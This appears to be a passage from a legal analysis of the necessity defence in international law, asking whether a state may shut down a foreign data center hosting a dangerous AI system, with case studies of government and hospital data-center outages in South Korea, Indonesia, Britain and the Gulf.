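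If Luxembourg were State H and the AI system were in the same building as Estonia's servers, the effect of a shutdown on Estonia would depend on whether its systems at home were working. Normally they are, and losing the copies of its records in Luxembourg for a week would hardly matter. But Estonia keeps those copies so that it can restart its state from abroad if it cannot run its systems at home. If an attack had already disabled those systems, the government would be working from the records in Luxembourg, and a shutdown could leave it unable to collect taxes or establish who owned what.

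Paragraph 1(b) protects states "towards which the obligation exists", so Estonia's position depends on whether State A owes Estonia that obligation. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg makes the premises inviolable, but it does not bind State A, which is not a party to it. It is also unclear whether the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects embassies, covers servers. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* quotes Laura Kask, who explains that Estonia wanted its own agreement to avoid being the first to test the question in court.

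Estonia has a better argument from sovereignty, because many states treat interference with inherently governmental functions as a violation. Switzerland's position, which Arimatsu and Schmitt quote, gives the example of altering or deleting data in a way that disrupts social services, elections or tax collection. State A could answer that sovereignty protects territory and that it entered only Luxembourg's. But it interrupted an Estonian government function, even though the machines were in Luxembourg. If a tribunal accepted this argument, State A would owe the obligation to both countries and would have to show that it had not seriously impaired the essential interests of either.

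The gap is wider for ordinary customers of a regional hub. Suppose 100 private hospitals in five of State H's neighbours keep their only records in the data center, while State H's own hospitals use a different one. State A breaks into the data center and acts nowhere outside State H. It has interfered with no government function in the neighbouring countries, and it may have broken no obligation to them. Read literally, paragraph 1(b) could then count State H's minor losses and ignore the hospitals that cannot treat patients properly, unless their losses amount to harm to the international community as a whole.

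This has some logic, because a plea of necessity is only an excuse, and State A does not need an excuse for what it did to the neighbours if it broke no obligation to them. The result is still hard to defend, since State A could plead necessity more easily if the worst harm fell on countries with no legal claim.

Some of the neighbours could show that State A did owe them an obligation. Some states judge violations of sovereignty by their effects, and on their view loss of functionality can qualify. A neighbour whose hospital equipment stopped working when the remote servers went down could therefore argue that the violation took place on its own territory. Spáčil reports that the Tallinn experts accepted that necessity can justify "bleed-over effects" of this sort in third states. If State A needs the plea of necessity for those effects, it must also meet the plea's conditions with respect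 to the states that suffer them. The neighbour's argument is weaker if its hospital's computers still work but have no records to display.

State H could also raise its neighbours' losses on their behalf. In paragraph 17 of the commentary, the Commission described the states whose interests count as "the other State or States concerned", which is broader than the article's own wording, and said that all the competing interests, "individual or collective", should be assessed. The Commission may not have meant to widen the article, but a tribunal would have good reason to follow the broader wording, which makes more sense when one building can hold the medical records of half a dozen countries. Article 27 would help the neighbours less. In discussing that article, the Commission mentioned compensation for "any State directly affected", which could well include them, but the money would arrive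 long after patients needed treatment.

### The international community as the injured party

Paragraph 1(b) also bars an act that seriously impairs an essential interest of the international community as a whole. Tribunals have said very little about this limit. The main exception is von Pezold, where the arbitrators called earlier tribunals' treatment of paragraph 1(b) "notably lacking" and set out to fill the gap.

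The case concerned Zimbabwe's fast-track land reform, under which the government took farms from white owners without compensation from 2000 onwards. The tribunal started from the rule against racial discrimination, an obligation every state owes to all others. It found that the program treated people differently by race, then asked whether this was justified. It accepted that a state may favour a group that earlier governments had wronged, and it did not object to Zimbabwe's earlier redistribution of land with compensation. But Zimbabwe defended the fast-track program as a way to calm unrest, an argument the tribunal had already rejected under paragraph 1(a). The tribunal therefore found the discrimination unjustified. By breaking this obligation, Zimbabwe had impaired the international community's interests, and paragraph 1(b) ruled out the plea.

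*Invested in Whiteness* criticizes the finding about discrimination as a symptom of wider patterns in how international lawyers argue about race. Zimbabwe asked a committee to annul the award, arguing in part that the tribunal had failed to apply the proper law on necessity. The committee refused in November 2018.

The tribunal's reasoning on paragraph 1(b) is thin in places. It inferred an impairment from a breach without asking how serious the impairment was, although the article requires it to be serious. It also relied on its findings about the other conditions to decide that the discrimination was unjustified, so paragraph 1(b) excluded nothing further. And it held that the same breach fell under Article 26, which concerns peremptory norms, but declined to decide whether the norm was peremptory. None of this changed the outcome, because Zimbabwe had failed nearly every other part of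 the test.

If a tribunal followed von Pezold, it would ask whether State A's shutdown broke an obligation owed to all states. A brief remote intrusion probably would not, because it violates only State H's sovereignty, but an air strike that amounted to aggression would. If State A knew the shutdown would kill hospital patients, State H could invoke the right to life, though states disagree about how far their human rights duties extend to people abroad whom they affect only through a computer network.

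That cannot be the whole test, because the article protects the international community's interests as well as the obligations owed to it. Suppose the data center also ran a system that most countries used to track disease outbreaks, or one that much of the world's banking needed to settle payments. Disabling the center might breach an obligation owed only to State H and still do serious damage almost everywhere. Damage on that scale would seriously impair an interest of the international community on any sensible reading of the article.

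Arimatsu and Schmitt add a less tangible interest, the strength of the law itself. Every successful plea of necessity lets a state exempt itself from a rule, and enough exemptions weaken the law for everyone. The worry is sound, but if it counted as serious impairment by itself, no plea could succeed. State H's argument about sovereignty has the same problem. Arimatsu and Schmitt give the worry a smaller role, as a reason to treat doubtful cases of impairment as serious. This would count against State A if, for example, nobody could establish how many hospitals had lost their records, or for how long.

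## What a country loses when its data centers stop

Both states would cite past data center outages. South Korea lost its main government data center to a fire in 2025, Indonesia lost one to ransomware in 2024, and Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. These cases differ somewhat from State A's plan, because fires and drones destroy equipment that a remote shutdown would leave intact, and ransomware gangs, unlike State A, want the outage to cause harm. But State H's people, like the people who depended on those data centers, would have no warning.

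### The fire in Daejeon

The National Information Resources Service runs about 1,600 computer systems for South Korea's ministries and local governments, more than a third of them in Daejeon. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers there were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room to keep any battery fire from spreading to the servers. One of the batteries sparked and started a fire that burned out the room.

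Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, reports that the fire destroyed 96 systems and that staff switched off another 551 to protect them from the heat. Most of the outage was therefore deliberate, which makes it a better model for State A's shutdown than most fires would be, because staff turned off working machines and later had to restart them.

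Turning them on again took months. By Monday evening, three days after the fire, just over 70 of the 647 systems were working, according to The Korea Times' *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents* (2025). The government later raised its count of affected systems to 709. It had restored 309 of them by 15 October, as Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire* reports. The last 16 came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a South Korean government plan for rebuilding its computing. Even if none of the 309 systems restored by mid-October had burned, about 300 other systems that had not burned were still down after 19 days.

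State A could fairly reply that the fire slowed the restart. Staff had to repair the cooling and clean dust out of other server rooms, and a remote shutdown would not leave dust. But the center had also never decided which systems to restart first, and State H may not have either. Financial News' *BAI* (2026), which covers an investigation by South Korea's state auditors, reports that the center's staff concentrated on the worst-damaged rooms. Twelve of the 58 systems with the highest recovery priority took more than three weeks to restore.

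For most people the outage was a nuisance. A 25-year-old who had postponed a trip was waiting at a community center in Seoul for graduate school application documents that she would normally have got online. An official tracked the missing services on sticky notes, and some ministries did urgent paperwork by hand.

Welfare applicants had to apply in person or by phone or fax. Most welfare benefits had gone out on 25 September, the day before the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *Organ Transplant Management System Down, Emergency Allocations Handled Manually*, so the health ministry expected no immediate payment crisis. A fire two days earlier might have left families waiting for money just before Chuseok, one of the country's main holidays. State A can't rely on lucky timing, but it may be able to choose a day after benefits have been paid.

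The largest permanent loss was G-Drive, which stored civil servants' working files. It held 858 terabytes, and about 125,000 people actually used it, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. The center had not backed it up because it was a large, slow kind of storage. The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly kept all its work there. Officials believed that finished reports had survived in another system. If so, the government lost mainly drafts and notes. The fire also destroyed a collection of national fire agency data that the center had not backed up.

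The center put the damage at 59.7 billion won, or about $44 million. The auditors commissioned another estimate, which came to 351.1 billion won, almost six times as much. About 70 percent of the larger figure consists of indirect and intangible losses that a repair bill would leave out, such as lost files and the wasted time of civil servants and citizens (Kim, 2026, *감사원 "국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공"*). Even the larger figure is about 0.01 percent of what South Korea's economy produces in a year.

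### Why the services did not move to another site

A well-prepared service can survive the loss of a data center by switching automatically to a second one, which engineers call failover. The second site keeps a copy of the programs and data, which the main site updates continuously. If monitoring software detects that the main site has stopped responding, it sends users to the second site, and they may notice only a short interruption.

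The National AI Strategy Committee describes several levels of preparation. In the most expensive, called active-active, two sites share the work all the time, so one can carry on if the other stops. In active-standby, the second site is idle until it is needed. South Korea's public health insurer told the committee that its standby systems take an average of an hour and a half to start. A cheaper method copies only the data, and staff then have to rebuild the service on other machines, which can take days. An ordinary backup, cheaper still, is a stored copy of the data that protects against permanent loss but does little to shorten an outage.

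None of the systems at the Daejeon data center had active-active recovery. The auditors found that 54 of the 709 systems had some kind of disaster recovery setup, and that staff managed to use only seven of these after the fire. For 237 systems, the original data and the backup were in the same server room, so the fire could destroy both.

The government knew about the problem. Lee reports that it had finished building a backup center in Gongju in May 2023 but had not opened it, and that money set aside in 2024 to equip the center went unspent. One agency told the committee that it had asked in March 2024 for a recovery system for one of its top-grade services. The National Information Resources Service refused a month later because it had not yet settled its policy on such systems.

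Even when a second site exists, it can fail. The interior ministry told the committee that recovery time approaches zero if the second site is within 50 kilometres of the first, but sites that close together are more likely to be hit by the same flood, blackout or war. Many organizations also never test switching to the second site, because a realistic test interrupts the service. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, does test it, by cutting the power to its own headquarters without warning its staff.

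### Indonesia's missing backups

On 20 June 2024 attackers encrypted the data in an Indonesian national data center in Surabaya and demanded $8 million for the key. The machines survived, but the government could not read the data on them, and it refused to pay. Fulcrum's *Indonesia's National Data Centre Ransomware Attack* (2024) reports that the attack disrupted 282 public services, including immigration, airport services and student registration, with essential services badly disrupted for four to seven days or longer.

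How long a service was down depended largely on whether it could be run elsewhere. The government moved its immigration service to Amazon's cloud, according to JURIST's *Indonesia confirms National Data Center cyber attack and refuses to pay* (2024). By 25 June it was one of only three services that were recovering, Antara's *Sejumlah layanan berangsur pulih usai gangguan PDNS 2* reports. Many others had no usable data to move. The head of Indonesia's cyber security agency told parliament that 98 percent of the government data in one of the compromised centers had no backup, according to Reuters' *Bulk of Indonesia data hit by cyber attack not backed up* (2024). Backup space was available, but using it was optional, and agencies had not done so in order to save money.

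On 26 June Indonesian officials said they could not recover the encrypted data. A week later the attackers released the key for free. By 25 August the government had used it to decrypt the data and had restored all 42 of its priority services, but about a quarter of the 2,120 services in a wider count were still down in late September, according to VOI's *PDNS 2 Service Completely Recovers, Kominfo Prepares Strategy To Prevent Repeat Attacks*.

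A tribunal looking at the Indonesian case at the end of June would have seen a permanent loss of government records, which by October had turned out to be a long outage. Encrypting State H's disks would be much easier for State A to defend than wiping them, provided that State A made sure the key worked and handed it over as soon as the danger had passed. Even with a working key, Indonesia needed weeks to decrypt thousands of virtual machines.

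### Hospitals and patients

The Daejeon fire took down the system that matches organ donors with patients. The health ministry said staff would allocate organs by hand, according to the urgency of each case. The outage probably came closest to endangering lives here, since a donated organ stays usable for only hours. The country's emergency medical servers were safe because a different organization ran them at another site.

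The fire also disabled the national system for reporting infectious diseases for 32 days, until 28 October. Doctors reported the most dangerous diseases to a telephone hotline. They reported most others by phone or fax to local health centers, which entered the cases in online forms that officials had put together within a day. The forms recorded 3,913 cases, about 95 percent of the 4,098 that the restored system showed for the same diseases and period. Some of the difference came from laboratory results that arrived later. There was no major epidemic at the time, and these substitutes might have worked much less well during one.

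Attacks on hospitals are better evidence of what happens to patients. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted England's National Health Service for about a week. The service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was above 19,000. Saira Ghafur and colleagues at Imperial College London later found no rise in deaths at the infected hospitals. That is reassuring about a short outage, but deaths are a crude measure and would not reflect a month's delay to a patient's cancer appointment.

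A longer outage in London did more harm. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in the south-east of the city. The hospitals' own computers were largely working, but doctors could not get test results as quickly as usual. The two main hospital groups postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures over the following months. The health service appealed for type O blood donors because hospitals could not match blood at their normal speed, and type O is safe for most patients. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died during the attack and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

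The best-known estimate of deaths comes from a study of ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, by Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. Normally about 3 in 100 Medicare patients admitted to a hospital die there, but during an attack about 4 in 100 did. The researchers estimated 42 to 67 extra deaths in total.

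The study is fairly well designed because it looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, so ambulances taking healthier patients elsewhere can't explain the result. But a few dozen deaths are limited evidence for a general rule. Ransomware can also disable a hospital's whole network, including scanners and laboratory machines, while State A's shutdown might cut off only the records that the hospital keeps in a remote data center.

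Suppose 60 hospitals in State H lose their records, and each has 150 older inpatients, for a total of 9,000. If losing the records did as much harm as ransomware, at one extra death per 100 patients, 90 more patients would die. If it did half as much harm, the number would be 45. State H might never be able to identify which deaths the loss caused, because the estimate comes from comparing death rates, not from examining individual cases. It could still put the estimate before a tribunal, and State A, which has to prove that the harm was not serious, would have to answer it.

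### Banks and payments

South Korea's banks used government systems in Daejeon to check their customers' identity cards, though the banks' own systems ran elsewhere. After the fire, banks asked customers for other identification or told them to visit a branch. This was harder for online banks, which have no branches. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Resident Registration Cards Still Unusable" Concerns Grow Over Prolonged Disruptions*, Toss Bank and K Bank suspended some loans immediately after the fire and later resumed them.

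The outage directly affected South Korea's post office, which is also a bank and an insurer. Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over Korea Post Logistics Disruptions* reports problems across all three services. Banking was back by Monday. Losing access to savings for a weekend is unpleasant, but most people can manage with cash or another bank's card.

A software fault can do similar damage without a fire. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for about 15 hours. Two automated processes that manage internet addresses had interfered with each other and left the address of a widely used database blank. Customers of several British banks and users of the American payment app Venmo had trouble using their accounts. A company that kept a second copy of its systems in another Amazon building in the same region could still lose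 service, because both copies depended on the same broken address.

The Gulf strikes showed that data centers meant to back each other up can fail together. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged another in Bahrain. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank was among the banks and payment companies that reported outages. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can lose one and keep running, but the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. To do that, a company needed a recent copy of its data and permission to take it abroad. Banks often have neither the time nor the legal freedom to move customers' records to another country in an emergency.

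If an AI system spreads, State A may have to disable several data centers at once. State H's banks may have no plan for losing three, even if they have prepared carefully for losing one.

None of these outages crippled a national banking system, but the danger grows quickly as an outage continues. People can manage for a day when an app stops working. If cards, cash machines and salary payments all failed for a week, many people would have trouble buying food and medicine, and State H would have a strong claim of serious impairment.

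### Backups and labels

Most of what South Korea lost was replaceable for a while by paper, telephones and queues. If State A caused a similar outage for a few days, it could plausibly argue that State H had suffered inconvenience on a very large scale and nothing worse. The argument gets weaker each week, and it never covers everything. State H could plausibly show serious impairment if

- patients missed urgent care because hospitals had no quick substitute for their records or tests
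- a large number of people went without the benefits or wages they live on
- the only copy of something like a land register disappeared for good.

The G-Drive loss is a borderline case. It was permanent and enormous, but the government could still govern, and the records of most of its final decisions seem to have survived.

A government's label is a poor guide to which losses will turn out this way. By 15 October, South Korea had restored 77.5 percent of its Grade 1 systems, the highest grade, compared with 43.6 percent of all systems. The label was of some use, but more than a fifth of Grade 1 systems were still down after 19 days. The emergency medical servers were unaffected because they were at another site.

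In August 2026 the government regraded 15,033 public systems by how much an outage would affect people's lives instead of by how many people use them, according to *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편* (Han, 2026). The committee's plan had already proposed a recovery time and method for each class.

| Class | Examples | Recovery target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident registration, organ and blood management | Within 1 hour | Two sites run at the same time |
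| A2 | Disease reporting, welfare applications | 3 to 12 hours | A standby site takes over |
| A3 | Internal documents, budgeting | 1 to 5 days | Staff rebuild the service from copied data |
| A4 | Agency websites, messaging | None given | Backup stored elsewhere |

A list like this would be more useful to a tribunal than the word "critical", because it shows how long a government thinks it can do without each service. State A could also use it to plan to restore the A1 systems first. But missing a target does not by itself show serious impairment. The disease reporting system now has a target of at most 12 hours, yet in 2025 South Korea went without it for more than 60 times as long and still counted nearly all the cases. A target also gives no protection until the government has paid for the second site. South Korea does not expect to finish recovery systems for 97 of its main services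 until 2028, according to *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (Han, 2026).

Paragraph 1(b) of Article 25 has no exception for a host state that neglected its backups, so the less prepared State H is, the more easily State A's shutdown causes serious impairment. A government could even protect an AI data center from shutdown by keeping the only copy of the country's hospital records there. Few governments would do this on purpose, because a fire could destroy the records, but Indonesia's agencies ended up in a similar position by trying to save money.

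State A would also struggle to find out how well prepared State H is. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that five days after the Daejeon fire, a legislator's office released figures showing that 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server. Auditors later counted more, but staff had been able to use only seven of the systems they counted. State A would need to know which of State H's second sites work, and the operator in Daejeon seems to have learned this about its own sites only after the fire.

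## Whether serious harm to the host state always defeats the plea

Suppose the AI system was about to kill a million people outside State H, and State A could stop it only by shutting down the data center. Sixty of State H's hospitals turn out to have stored their only copy of patient records there. They work from paper for three weeks, and 90 patients die who would otherwise have lived. State H proves that the shutdown seriously impaired an essential interest. Lawyers disagree about whether this defeats State A's plea, or whether the plea can still succeed because the catastrophe would have been much worse.

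### A limit or a comparison

Paragraph 1(b) of Article 25 appears to set a fixed limit, because its ban on serious impairment has no exception for an act that prevents something worse. Arimatsu and Schmitt read it that way. On this reading, State A's plea fails once serious impairment is clear, even if the danger it averted was far greater.

Arimatsu and Schmitt think State A's interest will always outweigh harm to State H that falls short of serious impairment, because State A can plead necessity only if a grave peril threatens an essential interest. To do more harm than that, State A would need a justification based on State H's own conduct, such as countermeasures or self-defence, but State H has done nothing wrong.

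The International Law Commission explained the same condition as a comparison in paragraph 17 of its commentary. After repeating that the act must not seriously impair an essential interest, it added that "in other words" the interest relied on "must outweigh all other considerations" on a reasonable assessment. On the balancing reading, this comparison is the test, and State A meets the condition if a million lives outweigh what State H lost. The Commission's 1980 commentary also supports this reading, since it required the interest a state sacrifices to be less important than the interest it saves.

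In defining the plea, the CCDCOE says that a state must balance its action against the interests of the states it affects. It says in the next sentence that the state must not seriously impair their essential interests. These two requirements are easy to confuse, and the CCDCOE cites paragraph 1(b) for both.

In most cases it makes no difference which reading is right, as the table shows. It assumes that State A meets every other condition.

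| Harm to State H's essential interests | Danger averted | Fixed-limit reading | Balancing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than serious | Grave | Plea succeeds | Plea succeeds |
| Serious | About as bad as the harm, or less bad | Plea fails | Plea fails |
| Serious | Far worse than the harm | Plea fails | Plea can succeed |

Past disputes rarely involved the case in the bottom row, in which a state does serious damage to another country to prevent something far worse. An unpaid debt or a seized fishing boat seldom impairs anything essential, so nobody had to choose between the readings. An AI catastrophe could raise this case because it is one of the few dangers that would be far worse than a national outage.

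Balancing can occasionally be stricter than a fixed limit. Suppose the shutdown slows hospital computers in 30 countries for two days, and the harm in each country is a little less than serious. Under a fixed limit, none of these harms would defeat the plea, unless a tribunal found that they add up to harm to the international community as a whole. But the Commission wanted states to assess collective interests as well as individual ones, so in a balancing test the 30 harms together might outweigh a danger to a few hundred people in State A.

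The fixed-limit reading fits the article's wording better. If the Commission had wanted a comparison, it could have written one into paragraph 1(b), and an explanatory comment should not remove a condition from the text it explains. Paragraph 17 also makes sense as an additional requirement, under which State A must stay within the limit and its interest must outweigh all the others. The main difficulty is the phrase "in other words", which suggests that the Commission saw no difference between the limit and the comparison.

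### How governments describe the limit

Governments that have written about necessity in cyberspace mostly set a fixed limit on the harm it can excuse. France's 2019 statement, in the CCDCOE collection, refers to measures that "do not seriously harm a vital interest of the State concerned". The Netherlands requires that the act not seriously interfere with another state's essential interests, and the Czech Republic has a similar condition about serious impairment. None of the three says that a great enough danger would override the limit.

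France's wording may be slightly more favorable to State A. A "vital" interest could be narrower than an essential one, so France might accept serious harm to State H's tax collection but not to its hospitals. However, France also uses "vital" for the interest it would be protecting, so a narrow meaning would also make the plea harder to invoke.

Norway's 2021 statement comes closest to the balancing reading. It describes necessity as temporary non-compliance with "international obligations of lesser weight or urgency" and does not mention serious impairment. State A would certainly quote it, but Norway is comparing obligations, not the harm caused by breaching them. A shutdown breaches the same obligation to respect State H's sovereignty whether the machines run a hospital or a video game, and whether it lasts an hour or a month. Taken literally, Norway's test would therefore ignore harm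 to the hospital's patients. Norway was probably summarizing the existing rule, not proposing a new one.

Of the other four governments in the collection, Japan accepts the requirements of Article 25 as they stand. Germany, Sweden and Switzerland describe the danger that can justify the plea but not the harm that can defeat it, although Germany makes clear that it lists only some of the conditions.

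### Whether the limit is customary law

State A could also argue that paragraph 1(b) does not bind it. The Articles are not a treaty, so the paragraph's limit on harm to others applies to State A only if it is customary law, and Schaller and Sloane both doubt that it is. Schaller accepts that custom recognizes the plea and requires an essential interest, a grave and imminent peril, and the lack of any other means, but he finds too little state practice to support that limit. Sloane goes further and argues that much of Article 25 was new law when the Commission adopted it.

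Their main evidence is that states did not weigh competing interests in the older disputes. In 1829 Mexico expected a Spanish attack and detained a British ship, the *Chichester*, under an embargo meant to keep news from the Spanish squadron. Herbert Jenner, a legal adviser to the British government, told the government that a nation's first duty is to preserve itself, and that the law would therefore allow any necessary measure, "although it may in some degree infringe upon the rights of others". He did not ask whether Britain had lost more than Mexico had gained. When Britain and the United States argued over the *Caroline*, they also did not compare their interests, but disputed whether Britain's need had been overwhelming.

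Sloane makes the same point about the Ottoman Empire's failure to pay Russia on time. He thinks the empire would probably have had a good defence if Article 25 had been in force, because its finances were in a terrible state and a late payment could hardly have harmed an essential interest of Russia. The 1912 tribunal did not compare the two states' interests in this way.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A rule against seriously harming another state's essential interests would have made no difference in most of these disputes, because the harm was a detained ship, a late payment or a lost catch of seals. The *Caroline* raid, which killed Americans on American soil, comes closest to an exception. The old writers also gave some weight to the other state's interests. Sloane quotes the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who thought that a starving nation could force its neighbours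 to sell it food at a fair price. But he was writing about neighbours "who have more than they want for themselves", and did not say that the nation could leave them to starve.

State H's best argument comes from the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment in the Danube case. The Court listed the conditions for necessity, including that the act must not have seriously impaired an essential interest of the other state, and concluded, "Those conditions reflect customary international law." Schaller questions whether the Court meant to endorse the whole of the Commission's draft, noting that its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank referred more cautiously to a text by the Commission. Sloane instead reads the 2004 opinion as a second endorsement without analysis. The 1997 sentence is still hard to discount, because it comes straight after the list.

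A better objection is that the Court cited only the Commission's draft. Hungary and Slovakia had both relied on that draft, so neither had a reason to challenge it. Seven years earlier, the arbitrators in the *Rainbow Warrior* dispute between New Zealand and France had called the draft controversial. Schaller considers this significant, though the arbitrators were referring to the draft in general, not to this limit. According to Sloane, Sarah Heathcote takes a middle position. She thinks that Article 25 mostly records custom and that only its protection for the international community as a whole is new.

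State A would probably lose this argument today. Schaller expected state practice on cyber operations to clarify the rule, and all the statements in the CCDCOE collection date from after his article. They are not examples of practice, but they still have some value as evidence. The governments were explaining when they might respond to hackers, so they had good reason to leave the limit out, yet France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic included it.

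State A might regret relying on Sloane even if it won, because the older rule he describes protects only a state's existence, though it sets no limit on harm to others. State A could not combine the old freedom to harm others with the modern, wider list of essential interests. It could not plead the older rule to save a million people in other countries, or even a million of its own if the state itself would survive. Schaller's view would suit State A much better, since he doubts only the limit. But he warns that this doubt makes it easier for states to act without properly considering the consequences for others.

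### Saving oneself and choosing the lesser evil

Sloane explains the change in the law with an old example from criminal law. Several people are adrift in a lifeboat without enough food, and one of them kills and eats another. After the rescue, the killer pleads necessity.

Someone who kills in a boat to survive could offer two defences. The first is self-preservation, the idea that the law cannot expect anyone to die in order to obey it. It covers a survivor who killed three people to save himself as fully as one who killed a single person. The second is that the killing was the lesser evil, because it is better for one person to die than for everyone in the boat to die. This defence fails if the survivor killed three people to save only himself. Sloane argues that the early law of nations followed the idea of self-preservation and that Article 25 resembles the second defence, a choice of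 evils.

Self-preservation and choice of evils can give opposite answers when applied to states. If State A has 5 million people and faces destruction, self-preservation allows it to save itself even by ruining a country of 50 million, but a choice of evils does not. If the catastrophe threatens only other countries, as in the hospital example, State A can't plead self-preservation but has a good defence based on a choice of evils.

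A fixed limit is closer to an 1884 English ruling than to either idea. Survivors of a real case like this were on trial, and the judges held that not even such desperate circumstances could justify killing an innocent person. Arimatsu and Schmitt similarly think a state that has done nothing wrong does not have to give up its essential interests because someone else needs them more.

The difference also affects what others may do. In national law, an act that is the lesser evil is normally justified, so other people may help and should not interfere. If the law merely excuses the person who acted, others may not help and may try to stop the act. Sloane thinks the distinction could matter just as much between states. On that view, if the shutdown is justified, State A's allies may help take down the backup site. If it is only excused, they may not, and State H's engineers may try to switch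 the machines back on.

Sloane is wary of applying choice-of-evils reasoning between states. Within a country, the legislature and the courts roughly rank values, such as life above property, and a defendant has to choose the lesser evil by that ranking, not his own. States have no common legislature, and their officials are supposed to put their own citizens first. Sloane also worries that few international courts could check such judgments, but still recommends an open assessment of the competing interests, guided by human welfare rather than the survival of states for their own sake.

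### The Argentine arbitrations

Sloane found no case before this century in which an international tribunal had upheld a plea of necessity. That changed after Argentina's financial collapse of 2001–02, which led foreign investors to bring more than 40 arbitrations over its emergency economic measures. Lawyers often cite four of the resulting decisions, CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra, because the tribunals had to apply Article 25 to a real crisis.

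The decisions offer limited guidance on paragraph 1(b). According to Schaller, the tribunals generally considered whether Argentina's breaches had seriously impaired essential interests of the states to which it owed its obligations. All four assumed that Article 25 records customary law, and only the CMS tribunal cited some of the older disputes in support.

The claimants in all four cases were American energy companies suing under an investment treaty between Argentina and the United States, so Argentina owed the obligations to the United States. Even a large loss to such a company would hardly affect an essential interest of the United States, so a tribunal could find that Argentina had not crossed the limit without defining the limit. A finding that an investor had suffered serious harm would not show that the investor's country had.

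Investors' losses also differ from patients' losses because money can largely make up for them. A tribunal can award a gas company three years of lost revenue with interest, but it can't bring back a patient who died because a doctor didn't know about an allergy. Investors also choose to invest in a foreign country and can charge more if the risk is high, whereas State H's patients did not choose to depend on a building that also housed a dangerous AI system.

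The tribunals' critics also disagreed about compensation. Sloane reports that the LG&E tribunal took Argentina's necessity to mean that it never had to compensate the investors for their losses during the crisis. He thinks this was a mistake, because Article 27 leaves the question of compensation open. The tribunal's position would be even harder to defend if State H's hospitals were the ones seeking compensation.

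### If everyone would have died

The obvious objection to a fixed limit is that it applies however large the catastrophe is. Even if the AI system had been about to kill nearly everyone on Earth, State A's shutdown would still have been unlawful because 60 hospitals lost their records. Few people would respect a rule with that result, and few governments would obey it. Sloane thinks it fanciful that a state would decide it had to break the law to survive and then hold back because of another state's interests.

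The International Court of Justice has been reluctant to rule that a state must accept its own destruction. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, it left room for their lawful use in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's "very survival" was at stake. Sloane considers this a remnant of the old doctrine of self-preservation that does not belong in modern law. He may be right, but judges who hesitated to rule out nuclear weapons would be unlikely to require the protection of a host state's hospital records at the cost of human extinction.

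This example is weaker evidence against the fixed limit than it seems, because State H's people would die too. Their government would have strong reason to consent to the shutdown, and with its consent State A would not need to plead necessity. If there was no time to ask, a tribunal could compare State H's losses with those it would have suffered without the shutdown, and find that the shutdown had not made it worse off. The hard case is a catastrophe that would not have harmed State H, such as the one that would have killed a million people elsewhere.

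Even then, a defender of the fixed limit can say that it makes State A pay for saving a million people, rather than obliging State A to let them die. Under Article 31, a state that acts wrongfully must make full reparation for both material and moral damage. The International Law Commission gave the loss of loved ones as an example of moral damage. If the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open only compensation for material loss. If the plea failed and a tribunal valued each of the 90 deaths at $10 million, State A would owe $900 million for them, a large sum but not a reason to let a million people die.

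This answer works if the shutdown is over, but not if it is still going on. A state has to stop a continuing wrongful act, so State A would have to hand back control of the machines once the harm to State H became serious, even if the AI system was still dangerous. State H would want to keep the system off, but a rival state might restart it. A finding that the shutdown was wrongful would also expose State A to countermeasures, and allies that knowingly helped could be responsible too.

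A tribunal that could not accept these results would probably not announce an exception to the limit. It could more easily use paragraph 17 to hold that three weeks without records was not "serious" when the alternative was a million deaths. The tribunal would then in effect be balancing the competing interests, and State H could fairly complain that it had redefined "serious" to favor the other side.

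### Strong states and small ones

The balancing reading also gives disturbing results. Suppose State A has 300 million people and State H has 3 million. A disaster that killed 1% of State A's people would kill as many as live in State H. If a tribunal compared only the number of lives at stake, State A could justify doing almost anything to State H to prevent that disaster. A fixed limit protects small countries from this, because their hospitals are as essential to them as a large country's are to it.

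States that can disable a foreign data center tend to be powerful, and they may be quick to believe that their own values matter more. In 1999 Belgium defended NATO's bombing of Serbia, which aimed to stop atrocities against the Albanian majority in Kosovo. Its counsel told the International Court of Justice that necessity allows a state to break a rule to protect "values which are higher than those protected by the rule". The Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Sloane does not dismiss the moral case for the bombing, but he points out that the ban on force is also a fundamental value, and that states had not agreed which value mattered more. Article 25 does not cover bombing, but a government could make Belgium's argument about a cyber operation.

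A tribunal balancing the two states' interests can consider more than the number of deaths on each side. The Commission required the acting state's interest to outweigh *all* other considerations. These could include State H's innocence, its lack of any say in the decision, and the danger of encouraging other states to act as State A did. A tribunal that gave them serious weight would require the harm prevented to be much greater than the harm caused. It would still find that a million deaths outweighed the harm to State H's hospitals, but it would not let State A cause 90 deaths in another country to prevent 100 in its own.

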